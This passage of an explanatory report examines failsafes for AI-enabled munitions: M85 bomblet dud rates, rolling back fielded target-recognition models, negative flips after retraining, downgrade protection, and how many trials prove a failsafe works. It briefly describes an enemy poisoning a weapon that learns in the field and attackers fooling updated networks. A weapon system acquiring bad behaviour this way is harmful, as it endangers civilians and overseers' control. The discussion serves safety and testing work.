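| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The combined rate for the three sites is about 11%, nearly five times the worst test result. The researchers also left out bomblets from shells that had opened too low or not at all, because those cases provide little evidence about the bomblet itself. Including them would have raised the rate at the third site to 25%, which is the more relevant figure for people living nearby.

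### Why the backup added so little

In the 2006 Norwegian test, 130 of the 9,408 bomblets did not explode as intended on landing. The self-destruct device then detonated 26 of them. It failed in another nine that had armed, and it could not work in the remaining 95 because they had never armed.

The backup thus failed in 104 of 130 cases (80%), whereas the mines protocol effectively allows a backup to fail in no more than 1%. The protocol does not cover bomblets, but the comparison shows how much a shared cause matters. At least 73% of the failures here had a shared cause, compared with a fifth in the worked example.

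Even among armed bomblets, the device worked in only 26 of 35 cases, or 74%. The manufacturer's trials had indicated 97%, according to a British defence ministry statement in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. Thirty-five cases are too few to give a precise rate, but earlier Norwegian tests also produced rates of 70% to 80%.

Few bomblets depended on the backup because the testers fired at hard gravel, on which the main fuze nearly always works. On soft soil or among trees, many more would have depended on it. The failure rate rose from 0.92% with the lower firing charge to 1.47% with the higher one, because the higher charge made the shells spin faster and damaged more of the fuzes.

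### How the findings were contested

Israel did not release its firing records, and some argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without them. Counting shell parts on the ground largely answers this objection for the three sites, though not for Lebanon as a whole, and King and colleagues did not claim a national average.

Their choice of sites is a more serious weakness, since they could study only places where somebody had already reported duds. Shells that left none would be missing from the sample. But this can't explain the whole gap. If bomblets failed independently at the worst test rate of 2.3%, three shells would leave 17 or more duds less than once in ten million tries. Bomblets from one shell share the same spin, so their failures are not fully independent and the true probability is higher, but the result would still be very unlikely.

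In April 2007 the head of the UN-backed clearance centre in southern Lebanon estimated that 5% to 10% of M85 submunitions with self-destruct devices had failed to explode, because his teams commonly found at least three duds per shell. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* quotes him and gives the centre's figure of 15% for a version of the M85 without self-destruction. The device may have prevented a third or more of the duds, although differences in age or manufacture could account for some of that reduction. Israel said that the failure rate for all its cluster munitions was below 10%, while the centre estimated 25%.

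Such disputes are common. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) notes significant discrepancies among published failure rates. In this case, the field evidence is a better guide to combat than the test results. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and well-kept ammunition.

Britain had argued that the M85 was not a "dumb" cluster munition because it had a self-destruct device. Britain withdrew the weapon in May 2008, and the new Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits it, as Cooke confirmed to Parliament (*Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, 2008).

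Lithuania revived the argument in 2024, when it cited improved self-destruct features in giving notice that it was leaving the convention. Norwegian People's Aid replied in *Notice of Re-release* (2025) that no weapon on the market or in development changes the main conclusions of the M85 study, and that no bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The organisation supports the ban and has cleared bomblets in more than 20 countries. To rebut its first claim, Lithuania would need to name a better weapon and publish field results. The second claim goes further than the M85 evidence, which covers one family of mechanical fuzes.

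### Danger to people nearby

A self-destruct device that works can still kill someone. The M85's fragments are likely to be lethal within 10 to 12 metres, and a circle with a 12-metre radius covers about 450 square metres. If 2,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors in a village, that circle contains 0.9 people on average. In fields with 20 people per square kilometre, it contains 0.009, so the same explosion is 100 times as dangerous in the village. Many drones carry much larger warheads. If a drone explodes high in the air, the fragments spread more thinly, but its engine and other wreckage still fall on whatever is below.

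The timing of self-destruction also affects the risk to civilians. In Lebanon, families went home as soon as the ceasefire began. People may still be sheltering when a bomblet explodes seconds after landing, but a mine with a 30-day timer may explode beside a family that has just returned.

A self-destruct mechanism that fails can make clearance harder. Deminers can make some older bomblets safe by pushing the slide back in, but the M85's self-destruct mechanism prevents this once the bomblet has armed. The M85 also has two ways to go off. UN deminers in Lebanon considered M85 duds even more dangerous than other types, according to the record of an expert meeting that the United Nations (2007) circulated.

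Duds that never armed can also explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded, though the researchers had expected none to.

A low claimed failure rate can also change how soldiers use a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch, which found that the promise of few duds led British forces in Iraq to take less care with the M85. Britain fired 102,802 M85s there. At the assumed failure rate of 0.74%, about 760 would have failed, but one bomb disposal expert recalled two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total.

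### What carries over to AI-enabled drones

The M85's failure rate of about 10% does not apply to a drone that flies alone. Many of the M85's failures came from violent spin, torn ribbons and bomblets that damaged each other as they left the shell, none of which affect such a drone. A drone's fuze can also be electronic. At the 2007 expert meeting, King explained that manufacturers can test every electronic circuit but only a sample of mechanical fuzes. A drone can check its self-destruct circuit before launch and, while its navigation still works, choose an empty place to come down.

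Shared causes of failure are a problem for these munitions too. Suppose that 100 of the brigade's 500 munitions find no target and cannot return, and that self-destruction fails in 10 of them. An independent backup that fails 1% of the time would leave 0.1 live warheads on average. If 73% of the failures also disabled the backup, as in the Norwegian test, about seven would stay live. This could happen if one computer ran both the neural network and the self-destruct timer, since a crash would stop both. The timer needs its own clock and power supply, but that supply must not be able to keep the main fuze live after the drone's battery is flat.

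Self-destruct devices on drones probably also fail more often in combat than in tests, because drones land in mud and trees after rough storage and handling by tired crews. Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, says that armed forces and manufacturers never investigate how often their weapons fail in combat, though mine-clearance organisations do. There is no comparable public field study of self-destruct devices on attack drones.

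The 2026 incidents described earlier are too few to calculate a rate, but they include both kinds of danger: self-destruction in the port of Constanța and a live warhead washed up on Lefkada.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a rule that comes close to covering drones released by a larger weapon. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation devices. The rule sets no maximum failure rate for either device, so a manufacturer could comply even if both shared a battery, a circuit board and a detonator.

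Armed forces have their own reason to want drones to self-destruct, because an enemy who captures one intact gets its radio, sensors and trained network. But self-destruction, like a strike, destroys any images stored on board.

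## How can a fielded AI model be corrected or rolled back?

The safeguards described so far limit the harm one faulty munition can do. To remove a fault from the network that all 500 of the brigade's munitions share, engineers must correct the software or restore an earlier version.

### From the tractor strike to a new model

Suppose the example munition has hit a tractor and the brigade wants the fault out of the remaining munitions. A full correction has nine steps:

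1. **Report.** An operator, a reconnaissance crew or a villager reports that the vehicle was a tractor. If nobody checks the wreck, the brigade may count the strike as a success and the correction never starts.
2. **Logging.** Engineers collect what the munition transmitted: its video, the network's boxes and scores, its position and the version number of its model. Radio video is usually compressed, so the network may not repeat its mistake when engineers replay the recording.
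3. **Diagnosis.** Engineers work out whether the error came from the network, the hand-written code, the mission settings or the camera. If the crew loaded a model for the wrong region, retraining will not help.
4. **Repair.** A programmer can change a rule or a threshold within hours. Retraining takes longer because somebody must first find and label pictures of tractors.
5. **Testing.** Testers run the new version on the old test images as well as on tractors. They need to test it on the munition's own chip, because converting a network for a small chip often rounds its weights and can change a label.
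6. **Approval.** A responsible official accepts the risks that remain.
7. **Signing.** The developer uses a secret key to attach a code to the file. The munition checks the code before installing anything, which keeps out files that an enemy has altered.
8. **Distribution.** Units receive the file over a secure network, or on a memory card if they have no connection.
9. **Confirmation.** Each munition reports which version it now holds. If only 480 of the 500 report the new one, somebody has to find the other 20 or forbid crews to launch them.

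The brigade can act before the new model is ready, for instance by keeping the munition away from farmland.

The US Navy has sped up part of this cycle for underwater drones that recognise targets, cutting the time for a model update from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. It worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and used the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Verdict reports that the new models were also trained against a wider range of threats. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, such a system must monitor deployed models, get data off the vehicles, retrain quickly and compile each model for its hardware. The brigade should not expect the same speed with single-use munitions, because they cannot bring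 their recordings home as an underwater drone can.

Concept papers from the Department of Defense (2019) called for automated testing so that critical updates would take days to weeks instead of months or years. They also recommended that every purpose-built system come with its source code, and that local experts be able to modify it. Retraining a neural network requires the training images, their labels and the training settings in addition to source code, and a manufacturer may not want to share them.

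### Dhahran, February 1991

The best-documented case of a correction that came too late involved hand-written software. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the air base there did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional auditor, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

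Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To predict a missile's path, the computer converted this count into seconds, but its 24-bit registers could hold the result only approximately. After 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds. The clock had by then ticked 3.6 million times, so the error per tick was

$$\frac{0.3433}{3{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}$$

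The computer used the time to place the *range gate*, the area of sky where the radar should look for the missile next. Because a Scud flies so fast, a tiny error in time moved the gate a long way:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, Patriot's range gate had shifted by 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

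The Army already knew about the problem. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and five days later, on 16 February, it released corrected software. The software took another ten days to reach Dhahran, arriving on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delivery time to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

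Restarting the system was a temporary remedy that needed no transport. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have left the battery unprotected for at most four and a half minutes in total and kept the shift to about 55 metres. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, and they had not used the Israeli data to calculate how long that was.

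The evidence came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had not, because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. Installing each of the six wartime software changes also took a Patriot out of action for at least one to two hours. GAO explains why the battery failed to track the Scud, but nobody can know whether an interceptor would have destroyed it.

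### An update that fixes 60 images and breaks 40

The Army could correct the Patriot missile system's time calculation without changing its rules for classifying aircraft, but retraining a neural network to correct how it labels tractors can also change how it labels other objects.

Suppose testers run the old and new networks on the same 1,000 images. The old network labels 900 correctly. The new one corrects 60 of the old one's errors but mislabels 40 images that the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but half of the new network's 80 errors are new to crews. The improvement may also be due to chance. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time.

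Researchers call the 40 newly broken images *negative flips* and measure them with the *negative flip rate*:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all test images}} = \frac{40}{1000} = 4\%$$

Negative flips appear even when developers change only a network's random starting weights. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two such networks with the same design and training photographs. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the images without improving overall accuracy. Starting from the old network's weights did not prevent negative flips either.

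Yan and colleagues reduced the problem with *focal distillation*, which trains the new network to match the old one's raw scores as well as the correct labels. Matching counts six times as much on images that the old network got right, so the new network has less reason to copy the old one's mistakes. These are the results for a smaller network that the researchers trained twice on the same photographs:

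| How they trained the new network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Matching the old network equally on all images | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Groups of 16 networks as both old and new model | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, while slightly raising the error rate. Groups of networks did even better, but 16 networks are too many for a small munition.

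The brigade's correction is harder than this, because the example network has no label for tractors and engineers would probably add one. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of labels from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate only from 8.1% to 7.1%. A new label may score higher than an old label that used to rank first by a narrow margin.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the raw scores of the new labels. The network must then learn to separate the old labels by a wider margin, and it keeps much of that margin after the bonus is removed. The method also trains the network to match the old model and a second, newly trained one where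 each is right. In one test on a large photo collection, ordinary retraining with extra labels raised the error rate on the old labels from 25.6% to 28.4%, with a negative flip rate of 9.2%. With the new method, the error rate was 25.5% and the negative flip rate was 6.0%, or about one image in 17. All the experiments used everyday photographs, not military ones.

An accuracy test can also miss a regression. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a network still labels an image correctly but can now be fooled by an attacker who alters it. A new model might recognise an ordinary tank as well as before but fail when the enemy paints a pattern on it.

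Whether to release the update should therefore depend on which images it newly misclassifies. If the 40 new errors are tanks that the network now fails to recognise, the brigade loses some chances to attack. But if five of them are ambulances that it now labels "armoured vehicle", the brigade should keep the old version even though it is less accurate.

### Keeping an earlier version ready

Rollback can be much faster than retraining because the earlier version already exists and units have used it. The developer must store that version's list of labels, score thresholds and the code that prepares each image along with the network's weights, because restoring the old weights with a new threshold, for example, creates a combination that nobody has tested.

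In a *two-partition update*, the munition's memory has two slots. The current version runs from slot A while the loader writes the new one into slot B. The munition checks the new version's signature and restarts from B. If the new version fails its self-test or does not respond within, say, 30 seconds, a small program that never changes restarts the munition from A. This catches an update that will not run, but not a network that runs normally and mislabels tractors, so a person has to notice the mislabeling and order the rollback.

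The second slot also saves time. If a crew needs four minutes per munition to load a version through one cable, restoring all 500 munitions takes 33 hours. If the old version is still in slot A and switching each munition takes 20 seconds, the crew needs less than three hours, plus the time to open the crates.

With a *staged release*, the brigade installs an update in a few munitions first and in the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the new network makes a serious mistake in one flight out of 50. The chance of at least one such mistake in $n$ flights is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 18% for 10 flights, 64% for 50 and 95% for 150. A brigade that starts with only a few flights will therefore catch frequent faults but probably miss this one. At 100 launches a week, 150 flights take about ten days and would include three serious mistakes on average. Crews can reduce the danger by flying the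 first stage without warheads. They can also run the new network in the background while the old one makes the decisions, if the munition's computer can handle both.

The old version must also still fit the equipment around it:

- **Sensors.** Ukraine's Ukrspecsystems improved cameras already in use on reconnaissance drones through software alone, according to tportal's *Ukrajinci opet pokazali da su maheri*. The update added AI image modes for fog, dusk and strong shadows. If a weapon's camera changed like this, an older recognition network would receive images unlike those it trained on.
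- **Maps and mission data.** If an update inserted "tractor" as label 2 and moved "truck" to label 3, the old network could misread a mission file written for the new one.
- **Neighbouring weapons.** Munitions that share targets need the same message format and the same labels, so a brigade may have to roll back all of them together.

Developers can deal with this by keeping a list of combinations that testers have approved and having the munition refuse any other.

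### When the old version does not help

Rollback works best against a fault that the latest update introduced. If the earlier network also mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, restoring it does not fix the error. The Army probably could not have solved its problem at Dhahran this way, because the time calculation dated from a design meant to run for only a few hours.

The old version may also be outdated. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how quickly battlefield technology changes. A network from six months ago may not have been trained on the enemy's latest decoys or the cages that crews now weld on to their tanks, and its good record comes from conditions that no longer exist. The brigade then has to choose between a network that misses many tanks and one that sometimes attacks tractors, though near a village it might be better to use neither.

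A weapon that is out of contact cannot receive a corrected model or be rolled back to an earlier one. Ukraine can launch hundreds of AI-enabled Hornet drones towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away, where they find targets themselves, according to an analyst cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger friendly forces or civilians. At 100 kilometres an hour, such a flight takes two hours, and a fault that engineers discover in the first minute will remain until the flight ends.

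A weapon could carry both the old and new versions of a model and hold fire when they disagree, or use the old one for inputs that the new one is likely to get wrong. The second approach requires a way to recognise those inputs. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and tested warning signs such as low confidence or a large change in output. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped. Some still identified risky questions well enough for a trial system that sent those questions back to the old model. Image networks in weapons may behave differently, and neither approach protects against a mistake that both versions make.

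Rollback is most complicated when a weapon learns in the field. The *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* say that such learning can keep improving performance, but warn that it also increases the risk of cyberattack. An enemy could repeatedly show the weapon misleading examples, such as tanks dressed as tractors, until it learned to ignore them. Engineers can save a copy of the network before each period of learning, but they may not know which copies predate the bad examples. Restoring an early enough copy also deletes anything useful the weapon has learned since. It is safer to freeze the network on the weapon, send the new images home and retrain centrally, so that all 500 munitions receive the same tested version. The weapons then adapt more slowly, especially in units with poor communications.

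### When security blocks a rollback

Suppose version 6 of the munition's software has a security hole that lets a nearby enemy change the target list by radio, and version 7 closes it. Version 6 still carries a valid signature because the developer produced it. An enemy agent who gained access to the loading equipment could reinstall version 6 and reopen the hole.

Designers prevent this with *downgrade protection*. The munition stores the lowest version number it will accept in memory where the number can only increase. Once the number is 7, the munition rejects version 6 even if it has a valid signature. If the brigade then discovers that version 7 mistakes tractors for tanks and version 6 did not, the same protection blocks the rollback.

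Developers usually restore an old network by putting it into the new software and signing the result as version 8, which the munition accepts because the number is higher. Testers must still check the combination, and the person who holds the signing key must be available. Developers can save time by preparing such a package before every release. They can also number the network separately from the rest of the software, so that fixing a security flaw in the radio does not prevent a return to an older network.

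Separate numbering has a weakness because the old network may be easier to deceive. The work on robustness shows that an update can also make a network more vulnerable, in which case returning to the old version improves security. Someone has to test both versions against known attacks before deciding which one to block.

Another option is an emergency code that lets one munition, identified by its serial number, accept an older version for a few days. A unit can then roll back that munition without exposing the whole stock to an attacker. But a stolen code would defeat the protection for that munition, and a unit whose communications are jammed may be unable to request a code.

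### Update speed in Ukraine

Fast correction matters most to armies whose enemy changes quickly. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, and company teams test the drones every day, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Daily testing and changes in battlefield technology every few months suggest rapid development, but the public evidence doesn't show how often units typically load new software or how often an update makes performance worse.

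US engineers have updated the software of the experimental X-62A jet within hours, but that aircraft has unchanging safety trips and a pilot who can take over. A munition with neither needs more testing before each software update.

### The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction

The Pentagon's autonomy directive requires weapons with AI to allow rapid reprogramming but does not mention rollback. A newer software rule that does, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026).

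The instruction covers software in use across the department, including firmware built into equipment. It exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. Developers must test their software against security and resilience requirements that cover at least "runtime protection, fault tolerance, and rollback/recovery mechanisms". Testers can cite this requirement when asking a munition's manufacturer to demonstrate a rollback. However, the instruction sets no time limit or success rate, does not specify which earlier version must remain available, and allows organisations to request exceptions.

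Its rules on AI are harder to apply to weapons. For every "AI-enabled capability", the department's organisations must set performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. The plain wording covers the example munition, but the rule appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to develop software. The same part requires a record of models, versions and important datasets, but only of those "used to generate or test software". A programme could therefore comply without recording which network is in which munition, which the brigade needs to know to carry out a rollback.

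The Department of War also wants frequent releases, automated checks and fewer delays, but it requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That rule would cover a change to the munition's arming code if an AI coding tool wrote it. It applies less clearly to a retrained network, because the new weights come from training and nobody can review them line by line.

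### Cloud models and models on the weapon

A model that runs on a central server is easier to withdraw than one copied onto hundreds of munitions. The operator replaces one copy, and every user gets the earlier version with their next request. A faulty update can reach every user just as quickly, so staged release still matters.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes such an arrangement. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and runs the safety software around them, including *classifiers* that check how people use the models. It does not put its models on *edge devices*, computers on the equipment itself, because that could allow their use in autonomous lethal weapons. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* adds that OpenAI engineers will work alongside government staff on classified projects. In principle, the supplier therefore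 keeps some ability to correct its system after delivery. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 limits that ability by requiring government approval for material changes.

A supplier may be unable to withdraw a model even if it runs on a server. Anthropic says its Claude models run on classified US networks for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see or control its technology once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company has no access at all after deployment. Anthropic had a legal interest in arguing this, since the Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk and accused it of interfering in military use. If the account is right, only the government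 can restore an earlier version of Claude on those networks, and a fault that Anthropic discovers elsewhere will persist there until officials act.

Neither arrangement suits a munition's final dive, because a model in the cloud is useless when jamming cuts the link. The Fourth Law's founder told NPR that the AI on its drone is very different from the kind that runs in data centres. Anthropic has also said that current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, The Decoder reports. Weapons that must work without a link will therefore keep carrying their own networks. Withdrawing such a network means reaching every copy, including any in munitions that an enemy has captured, which can't be recovered.

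Designers could make withdrawal easier by giving each network an approval that expires. Before launch, the munition would check that its network version had received a signed approval within, say, the past 48 hours. To withdraw a faulty network, the army would stop renewing its approval, and the 20 munitions that never received the update would become unusable within two days. But units cut off from headquarters might find that none of their munitions will launch during an attack. A longer approval period would help those units but leave the faulty network in use for longer.

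## How can failsafes be tested under realistic conditions?

The example munition now has several failsafes, including a geofence, a lost-link routine, a wave-off command and a self-destruct timer. Each should act only rarely, so ordinary flights provide little evidence that it works. Testers have to create the situations that should trigger each one, first on paper and in software, then with real hardware, and finally with soldiers in the field.

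### From hazard analysis to monitoring

A test programme starts with a *hazard analysis*. Engineers list the ways the munition could hurt someone and trace each one to its causes. For every failsafe, they ask what happens if it does not act, acts late or acts when it should not. The analysis is cheap and can reveal design faults that test flights might never expose, such as a self-destruct timer that shares a battery with the radio. It covers only the hazards that somebody thought of, but it gives testers a list of failures to cause deliberately later.

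The next step is *simulation*, which can find timing flaws that randomly timed tests may miss. Suppose the lost-link routine has a flaw like the one reported in the Fire Scout helicopter, where a command arrived just as the routine was about to start, and that it appears only if the command arrives within a particular 0.05-second window in a ten-second period. A test that sends the command at a random moment in that period has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw, and 300 such tests would still have a 22% chance of missing it. A simulator can send the command 0.01 seconds later in each run, covering the full ten seconds in 1,000 runs.

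But a simulator contains only the effects that engineers put into it. In the radar study described earlier, a network trained only on simulated images correctly classified 43% of real targets. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of how the Pentagon tests AI, recommends giving testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that programmes do not each build their own. That would save money, but an error in a shared simulator would affect every weapon tested with it.

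In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the munition's real computer, radio and sensors sit on a bench while a simulator feeds them artificial signals. This can expose delays that a pure simulation misses. An abort command might take 0.1 seconds to process when the computer is idle and 0.6 seconds when the neural network is using most of the processor. At 50 metres a second, the munition travels another 25 metres in that extra half-second.

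*Fault injection* means causing failures on purpose, and testers can do it in a simulator, on the bench or in flight. For the example munition, they could:

- cut the radio link at launch, during the search and one second before the dive
- shift the satellite position slowly by 300 metres, as a spoofer might
- freeze the camera image
- restart the computer in the middle of a dive
- load a model trained for the wrong region
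- replace the network with a dummy program that labels every object "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.99.

The dummy program is especially useful because it tests a munition's limits when the network is wrong about everything. A munition that carries it should still stay inside its area, keep to its time limit and obey a wave-off. If it does, engineers have direct evidence that those limits work even then.

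On a *test range*, the munition flies with an inert warhead through real wind and radio noise. Testers can jam its actual link, but authorities restrict jamming satellite signals because it can affect nearby airliners and phones. Range trials reveal physical problems, such as an antenna that loses its signal whenever the munition banks. However, they are expensive, and conditions on a desert range differ from those in a village.

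In *operational testing*, typical soldiers operate the weapon under conditions close to real use. The US autonomy directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, so an opposing team should try to deceive the weapon. This testing can show whether crews load the right keys, notice which mode the weapon is in and leave its monitors switched on. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which a bench test would not have revealed.

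After fielding, units should record each time a failsafe activates, whether it needed to, and each time it should have activated but did not. Only these records cover real combat, where the M85 bomblet failed nearly five times as often as in its worst test. But units can find a dangerous fault this way only after it has occurred in service.

Results from the early stages can also mislead. CNAS warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that testers, operators and programme offices keep revising the measures together. For example, a lost-link routine could return the munition to its launch point in every trial and still be dangerous if the launch crew has normally left by then.

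### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a failsafe works in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that would take more than eight years, compared with a month for 300 trials.

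Any failure raises the number:

| Failures observed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 47,500 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 63,000 |

If engineers repair the fault after a failure, they have changed the failsafe, and it is debatable whether the earlier successes still count.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same simulated flight 300 times with identical inputs amounts to one trial. Varying the conditions leaves fewer trials for each one. If testers divide 300 trials equally among six settings, such as snow, fog and jamming, and see no failures, they can claim an average failure rate below 1% for that mix, but only a rate below about 6% in each setting. A failsafe that fails 5% of the time in snow would still pass all 50 snow trials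 about 8% of the time.

### Why testers must cause failures on purpose

Suppose the munition needs its fallback in 1 sortie in 100. In 3,000 ordinary sorties, it would use the fallback about 30 times. Even if the fallback works all 30 times, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Observing 300 uses would take about 30,000 ordinary sorties, but only 300 flights if testers inject the fault.

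They can then combine the two rates. The share of sorties in which the munition needs its fallback and the fallback fails is

$$P(\text{needs fallback}) \times P(\text{fallback fails}) = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

If a failsafe works in all 300 trials with injected faults, the results can support a claim of fewer than 1 unsafe sortie in 10,000. Without fault injection, that claim would require about 30,000 sorties.

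The shortcut is weak because its first factor may come from peacetime flights, and because an enemy can change that factor. If jamming forces half of all sorties into the fallback, the same calculation gives up to 1 unsafe sortie in 200.

Injected failures may also be simpler than real ones. Switching off a transmitter cuts the signal at once, whereas a real link may fade, return for a second and drop again. In the 2017 Reaper crash, the link failed in only one direction and the emergency route had failed to load. Testers should therefore try partial failures and combinations of failures. Ten kinds of fault make 45 possible pairs, and flying each pair 300 times would take 13,500 flights. Testers can run all the pairs in a simulator and fly only the worst few on the range.

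Ordinary sorties are still useful for measuring how often the fallback activates needlessly. If a monitor wrongly sends the munition home on 1% of flights, 3,000 sorties will include about 30 cases, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. Tests that only inject faults cannot measure this rate, because the fallback should activate in all of them.

### Which results still count after a model update?

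Suppose the munition has passed 300 fallback trials and engineers then retrain its network on pictures of tractors. Repeating every trial would take another month at ten a day, and the engineers may have a newer model by then. Testers can keep the earlier results that the network could not have affected, but the other results don't show how the retrained network will behave.

| Earlier test | Does its result still count? |
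|---|---|
| Safe-and-arm device and self-destruct timer | Yes, if they have their own circuits and power |
| Geofence and time limit | Yes, if the new network does not slow down a computer they share |
| Lost-link routine | Mostly, but testers should repeat trials in which the network was tracking a target |
| Confidence threshold and out-of-distribution monitor | No, because both depend on the network's outputs or internal features |
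| Operators' success in stopping mistaken attacks | Partly, because the new network may make mistakes that are harder to notice |
| Recognition of targets | No, but testers can run the new network on stored recordings |

Even the first three rows require a quick bench check. A larger network may use more memory or produce more heat, and either could affect a failsafe running on the same computer.

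For results that partly carry over, statisticians can count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If $w$ is that fraction, and neither the old nor the new trials contain a failure, the approximate upper limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

With 300 old trials and $w = 0.5$, testers need 150 new ones to support the 1% claim again. With $w = 0.9$, they need only 30. Choosing $w$ requires a judgement about how similar the two versions are. A programme under time pressure has an incentive to choose a high value, so it should fix $w$ before testing begins and give its reasons.

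Most test results for a failsafe with its own computer, sensors and power remain valid through dozens of updates to the network, while a failsafe that uses the network's scores must be retested after each one. This is a strong practical argument for keeping failsafes separate from the network.

### Guidance and a smaller test office

The Pentagon published a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook on testing during development in February 2025. The autonomy directive adds rules on updates. Turning general principles into something a tester can measure is harder.

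CNAS recommends explicit guidance with testable measures for the Pentagon's principles on responsible AI. To measure the ability to disengage a weapon, a programme could require the munition to break off within 1.5 seconds in at least 99% of aborts, including aborts under a stated level of jamming. The programme could then use the 300-trial calculation to estimate roughly how much testing it needs.

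CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure. Otherwise testers may not know about this "hidden AI" and would have no reason to repeat a test when a supplier retrains it. It recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems as well, since a crash does not endanger a pilot. That could allow more trials, although people in support boats, on the ground and at the launch site are still at risk.

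More testing also requires people to plan and check it. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give it an independent view of whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He described some of its functions as redundant and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote one of the autonomy bills, called the cut reckless.

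The military services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut did not end testing. But an office with half the staff must either oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Failsafe trials are easy to drop because they are expensive and rarely change the main result, whether the weapon hits its target. The drone-boat accidents of 2025 happened too soon for the cut to have caused them, and they occurred in exercises and early trials rather than in formal operational tests.

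### Drone boats off California

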